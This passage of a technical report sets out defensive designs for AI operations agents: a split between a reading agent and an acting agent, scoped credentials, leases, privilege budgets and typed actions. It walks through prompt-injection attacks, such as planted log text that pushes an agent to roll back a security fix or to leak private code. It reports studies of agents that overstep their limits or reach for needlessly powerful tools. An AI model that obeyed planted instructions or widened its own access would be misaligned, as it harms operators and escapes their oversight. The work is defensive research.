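The shop can keep both abilities by giving them to different agents. The reading agent would get the logs, traces, tickets and settings, with passwords removed, and no tool that changes anything. It would also need to have no way of sending information out. That rules out web access, because the agent could put private data in a web address and whoever runs the site would receive it when the agent opened the address. It also rules out writing in tickets if customers can see the replies.

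The acting agent could restart services, run more copies of them and roll back deployments. It would read metrics, deployment records, current settings and runbooks that staff have reviewed, but not logs or tickets. Each agent would then have two of Meta's three properties.

The weak point is the handover from the reading agent to the acting agent. If the reading agent summarises hostile text, its summary can carry the hostile claim into the acting agent's session. Summarising was the most vulnerable task in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. An attack that imitated the end of the log and added a verdict that the activity was harmless distorted 96% of the summaries, and still distorted 38% when the model had to choose from prepared wordings. Most of the distorted summaries left out the break-in or played it down without explicitly calling it harmless, so a program that searched for a false verdict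 would have missed them.

Summaries also tend to omit warnings attached to the original text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment on agents' long-term memory in which merging stored notes kept a claim but dropped the limits on how far to trust it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Labelling each stored note with how much authority it had eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

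So the reading agent should pass on a short form with no prose. For the slow checkout, the form could have three entries: the service (checkout), the type of fault (slow since a deployment) and the number of the suspected deployment. An ordinary program would check that the service is one of the shop's 30, that the type of fault is on a prepared list, and that the deployment exists and belongs to that service. It would discard anything else. The program should also attach the label marking the report as based on untrusted material, rather than leaving this to the agent, because an attacker can plant a false statement of origin in a log as easily as a false remedy.

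With 30 services, ten types of fault and the five latest deployments of each service, the form allows 30 × 10 × 5 = 1,500 different messages. An attacker who completely controlled the reading agent could choose among them, but couldn't use them to convey a command, a web address or the name of a program to install.

The acting agent would check the report against its own data before choosing a repair. If response times didn't rise after the suspected deployment, it should refuse. It can send the result back in a similar form, so that if a repair fails, the reading agent can look again and both can learn from the failure, as some agents did in SREGym, though with more delay. The reading agent's full explanation would go only to the engineer on call, with the original log lines attached and the client's words marked.

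### What a hijacked reader could still do

An attacker could still cause harm with a false report that passes every check. Suppose the shop deploys a new version of checkout to close a security hole, and an attacker who wants the old version back sends a stream of failing requests and plants text that blames the deployment. The reading agent fills in the form, and the acting agent confirms that errors rose after the deployment. It then rolls checkout back, which reopens the hole. Returning a service to a flawed version was the most successful of the three attacks that Pasquini and colleagues tried, with a success rate of 93%.

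Outsiders can push up a metric's value even though they can't write text in it, so the acting agent would do better to check the response times of the shop's own test purchases. The shop can also mark deployments that contain security fixes and block the acting agent from reversing them, which prevents this particular attack whatever the reading agent reports.

The separation must also hold in practice. If both agents share credentials, or the reading agent can find a working deployment token in a settings file, a hijacked reading agent can make changes directly. If the acting agent can open the incident report for more detail, it will read the prose that the form was meant to keep out.

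The form also limits the repairs that the agents can make together. It works for restarts, extra copies and rollbacks but not for unfamiliar faults, so the reading agent needs a way to report "none of these" and leave the problem to the engineer. An attacker could provoke that answer and wake the engineer every night, but the shop would be no worse off than without an agent.

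## Issuing credentials

The split between a reading agent and an acting agent works only if each has its own credentials and can't access the other's. For each credential, the organization must choose whose identity it carries, what it permits and how long it works. An agent given an engineer's existing login inherits that login's identity, permissions and lifetime, which are usually poor choices for an agent.

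### The agent's own identity or an engineer's

An agent that uses an engineer's login has all of the engineer's permissions, including those unrelated to checkout, and its changes appear in the logs under the engineer's name. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group with contributors from Google, Amazon, IBM and other companies. CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent* describes an operations agent that makes unauthorised changes with reused human credentials, so the logs implicate a person.

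If the agent has its own identity, the organisation can give it fewer rights than any engineer, shut it off without locking anyone out, and list every change it made. If the entries in that list lack detail, investigators may know which tool ran but not who authorised it. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance recommends recording the agent's role, the resource, the action, any person the agent was acting for, and a number that links the agent's request to everything it triggered in other systems.

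An agent with its own identity can, however, become a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare let a compiler write to any file in the compiler's own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own permission and overwrote the billing records.

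The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when Tymshare added the licence. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have one for it.

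An operations agent with its own credentials can let people do things they aren't authorized to do. For example, if the agent can roll back the checkout service, a contractor who isn't allowed to deploy anything can ask it to do so. Having the agent use the requester's login avoids this, because the agent can then do only what that person could do.

The shop can get both benefits by separating the agent's own permissions from those it uses on someone's behalf, as CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes. A token for delegated work names both the agent and the person, and the system that receives a request checks the rights of both, so the contractor's request would fail. When an alert triggers the agent overnight, it isn't acting for anyone and has only its own rights, so the shop needs to set those most carefully.

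Checking both identities doesn't stop prompt injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats injection as a kind of confused deputy problem, in which the agent uses the authority of the person who set the task to act on text returned by a tool. Suppose an engineer with the right to roll back checkout asks the agent to investigate. If a tool returned text containing a planted instruction to roll checkout back, the rollback would pass both checks. The paper therefore argues that the decision to allow an action should also depend on the source of the content that prompted it. The "untrusted" label on the reading agent's report is a simple version of this.

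### Setting the scope from logged use

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* advises starting an agent's role with no permissions and adding only what each task requires. AWS has a tool that drafts a policy from the operations recorded in the log of past requests. AWS suggests rerunning the tool every quarter to find and remove permissions the agent no longer uses.

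A new agent has no log, so a team could draft its access policy from what engineers did during the last twenty faults, or run the agent on a test copy of the system for a few weeks and use that log. The engineers' record will miss rare repairs, and it may include powerful commands they used only because they were quicker. The agent's log may also include unnecessary access, since agents often choose a more powerful tool than the job requires. A policy drafted from that log would keep allowing those tools, so a person has to read the draft and remove the permissions the agent doesn't need.

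According to AWS, a common mistake is to add permissions whenever an agent gets an access error, without checking whether the agent should have made the request. Each addition looks small, but the permissions accumulate because nobody removes them.

The organization also needs to set a limit on the agent's permissions that no request, approval or budget within the agent's reach can raise. AWS calls its version a permissions boundary. It grants no permissions by itself. The agent can do only what both its role and the boundary allow, so the limit still applies if someone widens the role in a hurry. For this to work, the people who edit the role during an incident shouldn't be able to edit the boundary.

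For the acting agent, the shop's policy might look like this:

```
Agent:    checkout-repair
Owner:    head of the checkout team
Purpose:  restore checkout when it is slow or failing
Works only from the shop's own network

ALWAYS
  Read metrics and deployment records for checkout
    and everything it depends on
  Read checkout's current settings, with secrets removed
  Read runbooks that staff have reviewed

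FOR 20 MINUTES AT A TIME, DURING AN OPEN CHECKOUT INCIDENT
  Restart checkout
  Run up to 10 copies of checkout
  Restore checkout's previous settings or previous version,
    unless this would undo a security fix

NEVER, WHOEVER APPROVES
  Read stored passwords, tokens or keys
  Change or delete the order database or its backups
  Create or change roles, permissions or this policy
```

An engineer must still translate this into the cloud provider's policy language, but the head of the checkout team can read it and object to it. Microsoft recommends recording a named owner and a stated purpose for each agent, partly because permissions tend to grow without review. In its example, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, later wants it to fix what it finds, and adds write access without redesigning the role. Recording the agent's purpose at least makes that change visible.

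On AWS, the "always" part would go into the agent's role, the "never" part into the permissions boundary, and the middle part into temporary credentials. The network condition leaves the agent's permissions unchanged but makes a stolen credential much less useful outside that network.

### How a narrow role becomes wide

An agent's effective authority can be far wider than its policy allows, because the policy limits only the requests that are checked against it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* defines effective authority as the set of operations, each paired with a resource, that the agent can bring about at a given moment.

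Suppose the shop had written a shorter policy that mentions nothing except checkout. Each permission in it sounds harmless.

| What the role permits | What the shop overlooked | What the agent can do as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Read checkout's settings | The settings contain the order database's password | Read and change every order |
| Ask the deployment tool to deploy checkout | The tool can deploy all 30 services and doesn't check who is asking | Deploy any of the 30 services |
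| Edit labels, and restart anything labelled "checkout" | The agent can put that label on the database server | Restart the order database |
| Choose the role that a new copy of checkout runs under | One of the available roles belongs to the backup service | Start a program that can delete the backups |

Removing secrets from what the agent reads solves the password problem. The deployment tool is harder to deal with because it needs broad rights to serve all its users. Ready-made tools have the same problem. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege*, a coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. It can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs just two read-only tools in that repository.

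AWS's gateway for agents' tools runs under a single role, which must have every permission the tools behind it need. AWS recommends giving that role no other permissions and passing on the user's identity so that each tool can also apply the user's limits. Microsoft goes further and says every tool should recheck the role and scope on each call, because one tool that trusts the agent's earlier checks weakens all the others.

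Permission to grant permissions is the most dangerous entry in the table, because an agent that has it can remove most other limits. AWS warns that agents without a permission boundary may be able to raise their own privileges by creating or editing policies. The risk is less obvious in the backup example because the agent never edits a policy. It only picks a role from a menu, and the program it starts runs with that role's permissions.

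Permissions can also add up across systems. Microsoft points out that access to email, files, tickets and code may look safe in each system but together allow actions that nobody authorised as a whole. CoSAI similarly notes that two agents can pass data or requests to each other and together do what neither could do alone. *Authorization Architectures* lists limiting such combinations among the field's main unsolved problems.

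Nobody can list everything an agent might cause, but the shop can work backwards from the few things it must not lose. For the order database and its backups, it would list every credential that can delete them, then every program and file that holds one of those credentials, then everything that can start those programs or read those files. If the agent appears anywhere in that chain, its role gives it more power than it appears to.

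### How far practice falls short

Both earlier figures on excess permissions need some care. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* takes the 1% figure for permissions used in cloud accounts from a March 2023 Microsoft blog post, which reports the company's own study. The post also announced new features for Microsoft's identity product, so Microsoft had a commercial interest in the result. Unused permissions can also be necessary. For example, the right to restore a database from backup may go unused for years.

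The 99.8% figure for over-privileged GitHub workflows comes from a more transparent source. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) examined 447,238 workflows, which test and publish code, in 213,854 repositories. The paper counted a workflow as over-privileged if it could write to its repository, because most such work only requires reading the code.

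GitHub gave every workflow write access by default at the time, so the figure mainly shows that almost nobody changed the default. GitLab withheld write access to the code until a developer set it up. The excess access on GitHub could matter because an outsider could trigger 23.7% of the workflows by proposing a change to the code, and the researchers warn that attackers could use these workflows to run their own code.

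Practice has improved since, but slowly. Huang and Lin's *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* compared the same 18,938 workflows in December 2022 and September 2024. The share that didn't specify any permissions fell from 84.7% to 74.9%. In 2024, only 9.5% set permissions separately for each job, as GitHub recommends. These figures can't be compared directly with the 99.8%, because the sample consists of active, popular projects and a workflow that specifies nothing may have a safe default.

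Neither study covers operations agents, but the lesson about defaults probably carries over, because the administrator who sets up an agent is just as busy as the developer who sets up a workflow. Someone has to make an effort to widen a new agent's access if it starts with read-only access to one service, or to narrow it if it starts with access to everything. Judging by the GitHub figures, few people are likely to narrow it.

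### Standing access and leases

A credential with the right scope can still last too long. Suppose the shop's agent makes twenty repairs a month and needs write access for 20 minutes each time, or 400 of the month's 43,200 minutes. With standing access, the agent or anyone who stole its token could also change checkout during the other 99% of the month. A lease grants extra authority that expires automatically after a fixed time, so a stolen token would usually be useless.

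Leases also limit overreach outside incidents. An agent doing a routine check can't restart anything, even if it thinks it should. Leases help much less against an attacker who hijacks the agent during an incident, because the agent can then get a lease for what looks like a good reason. A 20-minute lease also leaves plenty of time for one bad command, given that the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

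A lease should ideally end with the task, but agents' tasks change while they work. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to comment on an issue in a code repository and then summarise it. Summarising doesn't require permission to comment. The safe way to switch is to clear the agent's context and work out its permissions afresh, but then the agent forgets what it has learned. If it keeps the context, a stranger's text in the issue could influence the choice of new permissions. The form that the shop's reading agent sends to the acting agent is one way round this, because it passes on a few facts without the original text.

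If a team can revoke a credential early, the expiry time is only a backstop. Revocation works only if the systems that accept the credential check whether it is still valid. Microsoft advises teams to rehearse revocation as they would test any other feature, including disabling the agent's identity and undoing its changes.

The service that issues leases also has to work during an outage, when the agent needs it. If it doesn't, CoSAI's rule for highly capable agents is to refuse the request and either hand control to a person or stop. That is safe provided the engineer on call has another way in. If a shop's engineers depended on the same broken service, neither they nor the agent could access the checkout system.

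### Where the official guidance disagrees

Microsoft, AWS and CoSAI agree that an agent should have its own identity and hold extra rights only briefly. They differ on what counts as one agent. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a single stable identity with time-limited permissions, and advises against creating a new identity for every task. CoSAI recommends a separate identity for each running copy of an agent, but elsewhere in the same document it calls for an identity that lasts the agent's whole life. AWS avoids the conflict by separating the agent's lasting identity from the role it runs under and the temporary credentials it uses for each call.

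The layered approach is the most practical for the shop. The acting agent keeps the name "checkout-repair" so that its owner can review a year of its work, and each run gets a number so that an investigator can tell last night's repair from the one before.

The disagreement about sharing credentials matters more. Microsoft warns that sharing a secret among several agents erases accountability and makes it slow to cut one of them off. CoSAI also wants organisations to start by eliminating shared accounts, but it allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share one, with protected keys that change regularly. The shop's reading and acting agents are such a crew. Microsoft's rule is clearly better for them, because sharing an account would undo their separation and the log might not show which agent had restarted checkout.

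Recommended durations also vary. AWS suggests sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, and CoSAI suggests seconds to minutes for tokens that delegate authority. These ranges aren't quite comparable, because an AWS session covers a whole task and a delegation token may cover only one step. Still, an hour is longer than necessary for a rollback that takes about a minute.

For high-risk agents, CoSAI also wants the credential to depend on proof that the agent is running the approved code and model, so that an attacker who swaps the model loses access. The other two don't emphasise this. CoSAI puts administrative agents in its strictest category, which also calls for a person's involvement. The shop can check its own code this way, but if it rents the model, it has to rely on the provider's word about which version is running.

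The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far mostly asked questions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans a project to demonstrate working examples and intends to produce a practice guide from it.

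In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published a blog post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Organisations will probably have to wait a while for a settled standard. The advice from Microsoft, AWS and CoSAI is sensible and mostly consistent with older security practice, but none of the three reports a test of how much harm its advice prevents.

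### Elastic least privilege

NIST's question about unpredictable needs has no good answer if the agent's permissions are fixed. Permissions broad enough for every task are too broad for most of them. If the agent instead starts with narrow permissions and requests each extension, people receive many requests and tend to approve them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users had approved 93% of permission prompts.

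Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a middle course in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (October 2026). The agent starts with little authority and can borrow more, but borrowing uses up a budget. Before choosing what to do, the agent can see how much of the budget the extra authority would use.

The owner sets a baseline of permissions, which the agent has without borrowing, and an envelope, which is the most it may borrow without a change of policy. The organisation's security team sets a ceiling, which rules out certain operations and combinations of operations for every agent. A separate program, the issuer, hands out the credentials and records what each agent borrows, so the limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

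Each permission above the baseline has a power, *w*. In the paper's examples, *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The agent pays a cost rate for as long as it holds the permissions:

cost per minute = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

The factor *h* makes repeated requests use more of the budget. It starts at 1, and each earlier request adds 0.25, which halves every 30 minutes. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of properties. It equals 1 / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the combination the agent already has. The main forbidden combination is the one in Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change something or communicate outside. With one of these properties *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three it would be infinite, so the issuer refuses the request whatever the budget.

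A session keeps these properties even after the agent gives up the access that introduced them, because what the agent read may still be in its context. The session loses them only when the owner starts a new task and the agent's context is discarded.

In the examples, the budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. A read lease lasts up to 60 minutes and a write lease up to 20. Authority returns to the baseline when a lease runs out, the agent releases it early, or the budget reaches zero. If a request is within the envelope but the budget can't support it for ten minutes, the issuer refers the request to the owner.

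A coding agent has to repair a public repository whose software no longer builds. It has already read public comments, which count as untrusted input, so *s* is 1.5 and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. It finds the fault after six minutes, having used 9 units, and requests write access. Writing to a public repository lets the agent communicate externally, so *s* rises to 3, and the recent request raises *h* for the new permission to about 1.22. The rate is now 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. The agent finishes six minutes later and releases all its permissions, having used another 84 units, for a total of 93.

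An agent that asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes would use 12 units a minute, or 240 in all. It would also hold write access more than three times as long as an agent that read first and released its access after 12 minutes. If it asked for both at the start but released them after 12 minutes, it would use 144 units. Prompt release therefore saves 96 units, and reading first saves another 51.

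Later, the agent summarises comments on another public repository, and one comment contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The hijacked agent asks to read one private repository a minute. Because it now has untrusted input and sensitive data, *s* is 3, and the repeated requests raise the total cost from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth repository. The ceiling blocks the agent when it tries to publish the code through the public repository.

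The budget doesn't cover a ninth repository, so the issuer sends the owner a request. It adds the next 21 requests to the same message, and the owner sees that an agent meant to summarise comments has asked for access to 22 private repositories. About 18 minutes after the first request, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. The agent tries again to publish what it has read, but fails because the session still counts as holding sensitive data.

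The budget firmly limits exposure, which is the power of everything the agent holds above its baseline multiplied by the minutes the agent holds it. Over any period, exposure can't exceed the starting budget plus refills and any extra the owner approves. For the 18 minutes of the attack, the limit was 600 + 5 × 18 = 690. The agent's actual exposure was about 116, from eight read permissions held for 11 to 18 minutes each, because the multipliers drained the budget much faster than the limit assumes.

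The bound needs four assumptions:

- every route by which the agent can act goes through the issuer
- the baseline doesn't break the ceiling
- someone has correctly labelled which resources are untrusted, sensitive or outward-facing
- credentials expire with their leases, and the issuer can cancel them early within a known delay

The first condition is the hardest to meet, because the issuer must account for all of the agent's effective authority. If the order database's password is in a settings file, the agent can use it without spending any units. The last condition is never fully met, because cancelling takes time, and during the delay the agent can exceed the limit by whatever it holds.

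Even when its assumptions hold, the scheme limits exposure but not harm. An agent can read a repository in well under eleven minutes, and if it has a way to send the code out, it could send it out in seconds. In the example, the ceiling prevented the leak, while the budget only limited how much the agent could read. Parkinson and colleagues accept this, and recommend that any authority whose misuse can't be undone either go in the ceiling or require approval for every use.

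The proposal is also untested. The examples come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the behaviour visible, and no one has shown that real agents respond to the prices. The bound holds even if agents ignore the prices, but the saving in the build example depends on the agent choosing the cheaper plan.

The idea of pricing access dates to a 2004 report for the US intelligence community. Researchers who later designed a version for employees worried that budget decisions would be a burden, and asked whether people would spend leftover budget just before it expired. An agent doesn't tire of comparing prices, but it also has no natural reason to save. A hijacked agent can also drain the budget on purpose. This is an annoyance with a coding assistant, but with an operations agent it could block a repair during an outage.

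The shop can proceed without waiting for the research, because its policy already has every part except the prices and the budget. The actions the acting agent may always take are the baseline. Those actions plus the repairs it may make for 20 minutes at a time are the envelope, and the policy's last block is the ceiling. With so few repairs to choose from, a simple cap, such as three leases a night before the issuer wakes an engineer, would probably serve most of the budget's purpose.

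## Choosing which actions the agent may take

Even with a narrow credential and a short lease, the agent has choices to make. Suppose its role allows it to restart one copy of the checkout service, restart every copy, or delete the service and create it again, and any of these might clear the fault. The organisation can leave the choice to the agent, tell it which actions to prefer, or enforce a shorter list of allowed actions. The first two options take much less effort, so it matters how well they have worked in practice.

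### What agents do when nobody states the limits

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how coding agents respond to vague instructions. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 kinds of task, such as deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. For each one, they wrote a complete instruction by hand and then varied it along three axes:

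- intent, or how clearly the instruction states the action (four levels)
- target, or how precisely it identifies the thing to act on, from a full name down to "the old one" (four levels)
- blast radius, or whether the action affects a contained system or a shared or live one (two levels)

Each task had 32 versions, making 2,208 instructions in total. The versions of a task differed only in wording, while the system, the tools and the correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of agent and model worked through the instructions with nobody approving their actions. A program then compared the system before and after to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than the task required.

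The agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract reports this as a share of all runs, but in many runs the agent asked a question or stopped without changing anything. Including those runs, the agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3%. The lower range better reflects how often a vague instruction leads to an unwanted change, while the higher range indicates how far to trust a change the agent decided to make.

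Agents did worst when the target was unclear. Of the runs in which they acted, 67.9% were correct and went no further than necessary when the instruction named the target in full, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Blast radius made almost no difference to whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. An engineer would normally be more careful with a live system. However, the agents learned about the stakes only from the wording, and they might respond more to evidence in the system itself.

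How often agents did too much also depended on the kind of system. When a task changed one self-contained object, such as a branch or a file, they did too much in at most 38% of runs. The figure was 59.8% for deployment and traffic, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Ji and colleagues attribute the higher rates to shared mechanisms such as routing and alerting, where a change can spread well beyond the thing the user named. The 77.2% figure covers the systems an operations agent works on, but it is less certain because it comes from only a few kinds of task (seven in the paper's list, three according to its limitations section).

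Vagueness isn't the only cause. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents clear tasks and a choice of tools. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios. Each offers six tools, three ordinary and three needlessly powerful, and any one of them can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. An ordinary tool edits the manager field and sends the usual notifications, while a powerful one rewrites every company directory using master credentials. The ordinary tools return temporary errors at first, so the agent has to decide whether to try again.

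Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst, the small open model Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, so language models don't inevitably behave this way.

Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, compared with 13 after trying one ordinary tool and 35 after trying two. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates of choosing powerful tools. This is a particular risk for an agent that repairs outages, because calls often fail during an outage. If the checkout agent's first restart times out, for example, it is in the same position as the agents in this test.

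General safety training didn't reliably reduce the needless use of powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. After training, one small model refused 79.5% of them, up from none, but its needless use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In another model, needless use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models directly on tool choice worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's needless use to 27.0%.

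Most of these models are old or small. Newer ones probably do better, but they still overstep, as the forbidden changes in Incident-Arena show.

### Whether telling the agent helps

An agent may choose a powerful tool because it doesn't know how powerful the tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), using all 544 scenarios and eight models. The team includes the three researchers who proposed elastic least privilege. It separately tested two measures, neither of which was enforced: a label added to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would work and to retry at the same level after an error.

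The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model:

| What the model was given | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone cut the first figure by 19.3 points, or about half, but hardly changed the other two. The model tried each of the three ordinary tools once, got a temporary error each time, and then used the powerful tool anyway, although retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. The instruction helped more, probably because it told the model to retry, and using it with the labels worked best.

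The rise from 18.8% to 51.1% was the largest improvement, though not the highest score. With the instruction alone, GPT-5.2 finished 68.9% of scenarios without a powerful tool, and adding labels lowered that slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool but finished only 11.9% of scenarios safely without help. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This counts as a failure on the benchmark, but a company might well prefer it to an agent improvising on a live system.

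The labels also worked nearly as well on two smaller models when the researchers replaced 30% of the label values with random numbers, so hastily assigned labels may still help. The result also means that a model will follow a wrong label, so an attacker who can edit tool descriptions could steer it towards the most dangerous tool. Parkinson and colleagues call labels a lightweight complement to enforcement, not a substitute for it.

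Two other studies seem to disagree about whether written limits work. In *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), ten models received a document stating what they could and couldn't do in a task, then picked tools from a list of more than fifty. They failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of requests, mostly by choosing tools outside the limits. Li and colleagues conclude that "stating the limit is not enforcing the limit". In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that nobody had told the agents. When the researchers stated the rules and ran the tasks again, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code proposed no out-of-scope actions.

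Some of the difference comes from how the studies count. *FORTIS* marks a model as over-privileged if it picks any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, so even a harmless tool counts against it if the task didn't need it. Some of the failures it counted were empty or unreadable answers. Its tasks involve email, online shopping and files, whereas the other study includes operations work. It seems that many agents overstep because they don't know the limits, and that clear rules help a great deal. But some agents overstep even when given the rules, and an organisation can't tell in advance which case it will face.

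The shop should tell the agent its limits and also enforce them. With both labels and instructions, Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Removing the powerful tools would have cut that to zero and left every task possible. In real systems, though, a repair sometimes needs the powerful tool, and an agent without it has to wake someone. Enforcement suits limits that the shop can specify beforehand, while instructions are more useful for the remaining choices, such as whether to try a restart or a rollback first.

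### From a free command line to typed actions

The loosest option that still enforces limits is to give the agent a command line under a restricted role. The agent can write any command, and the cloud provider refuses whatever the role doesn't allow. This option handles unforeseen faults best, and the agents in SREGym worked in much this way. But a role mostly controls which operations the agent can perform on which resources, and is poorly suited to controlling the details of each operation. In Kubernetes, for example, permission to change the number of running copies of checkout normally includes permission to set it to zero, which takes checkout offline.

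A list of permitted commands, which a program checks before each command runs, is somewhat tighter. But a command's name doesn't show everything it can do. The standard search tool `find` can also delete files, and `prisma migrate diff`, which looked like a harmless comparison, wiped 22 tables. The command line can also assemble a command from several pieces, so the text that the program checks may differ from what the machine runs. *CARE* (2026) warns that planted instructions can get through such gaps. It proposes a checker that puts each command into a standard form, decides the clear cases by fixed rules and sends the rest to a language model. This is an improvement, but it still relies on a model's judgement for the hardest cases.

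With typed actions, the agent has no command line at all. It chooses from a set of named actions and fills in a few arguments, and a program checks each value before anything happens. The shop's rollback could look like this:

```
Action:     roll_back_checkout
Arguments:  deployment   (a number)
            restore      ("settings" or "version")

Refuse unless:
  the deployment is checkout's most recent one
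  test purchases became slower after it
  it contains no security fix
  no rollback has happened in this incident
```

The agent can't name another service, because the action has no argument for one. It also can't choose which version to restore, because the program looks that up. The agent therefore doesn't choose the target, which is the choice agents in UnderSpecBench got wrong most often.

Esaulov and Wan (2026), in *CephMaestro*, built an agent of this kind for Ceph, a system that stores data across many machines. They list five things that can go wrong when a model controls such a system directly:

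- it invents a command or an option
- it skips a check that should come first
- it treats a request for a diagnosis as permission to make repairs
- it picks a dangerous value for a setting
- it keeps calling tools without making progress

The agent has 112 typed tools and can't write free-form commands. The program checks the arguments as well as the action, because the danger often depends on them. For instance, changing a setting for a group of stored data normally counts as medium risk, but reducing the number of copies to one counts as critical, because a single disk failure could then destroy the data. The program treats any action missing from its table as high risk. It also stops a session after ten steps or two minutes.

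The program gave the right risk level for all 95 labelled actions and held back all 37 high-risk workflows in the test. These perfect scores mean less than they would for a model, because the program uses a lookup table, which gives the same answer every time. They mainly show that the table agrees with the labels. The more useful result is that the best of five fairly small models still achieved the operator's goal 91.3% of the time, so typed tools didn't make the agent useless.

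*TuxBot* (2026), which tunes operating systems, uses a smaller version of the same design. The model proposes new values, a program rejects any outside the permitted set, and the previous settings stay in place if an update fails.

Typed actions should also be safe to retry after an interruption. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes what happens when a request times out and the agent can't tell whether it took effect. If the action is "add three copies of checkout", an agent that tries again may add six. If it is "run eight copies", trying again does no harm, so the shop should define actions by their intended end state wherever it can.

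The main drawback is that someone has to write and maintain every action. CephMaestro has about 14,000 lines of code for one storage system. The agent also can't make a repair unless someone has written an action for it.

### Rules written for each task

Typed actions are usually the same for every task, which suits an agent with one job. For an agent with many jobs, a fixed rule will often be too loose for one task and too strict for another. For example, deleting emails is reasonable if the user wants to clear out junk, but not if the user wants a summary of the inbox. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write new rules for each task.

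Conseca, a system that restricts what an agent may do, gives a model the user's request, the tools' documentation and any information the developer has marked as trusted, such as a list of staff addresses. For each tool, the model writes down whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like and why. An ordinary program then enforces these rules. In a test with 20 office tasks, an agent completed 14.0 on average without rules, 12.0 with Conseca and zero under a fixed rule against all changes.

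Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email containing instructions to forward messages about security flaws. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The trial was small, with one planted message and a model that is now old, but the rules did change with the task.

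Conseca checks each call separately, so it can miss harm that builds up over several calls. Suppose a rule lets the agent restart one copy of the checkout service per call. If there are ten copies, the agent could restart all of them within a minute, leaving customers unable to pay even though every call obeyed the rule.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to sequences of calls. Its example is a request to refund "the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would have to include reading transactions and sending money, so it would also let the agent send any amount to anyone. Checking the arguments against fixed values doesn't help, because nobody knows the right recipient until the agent has read the transactions. Sapien's rule requires the agent to read the transactions first, and then lets it send money only to a person and for an amount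 that appear in them.

For the shop, a simplified rule in Sapien's notation might be:

```
read_deployments(service="checkout")@seen
  . roll_back(service="checkout", deployment=PREDICATE(is_latest))
  . read_metrics(service="checkout")
```

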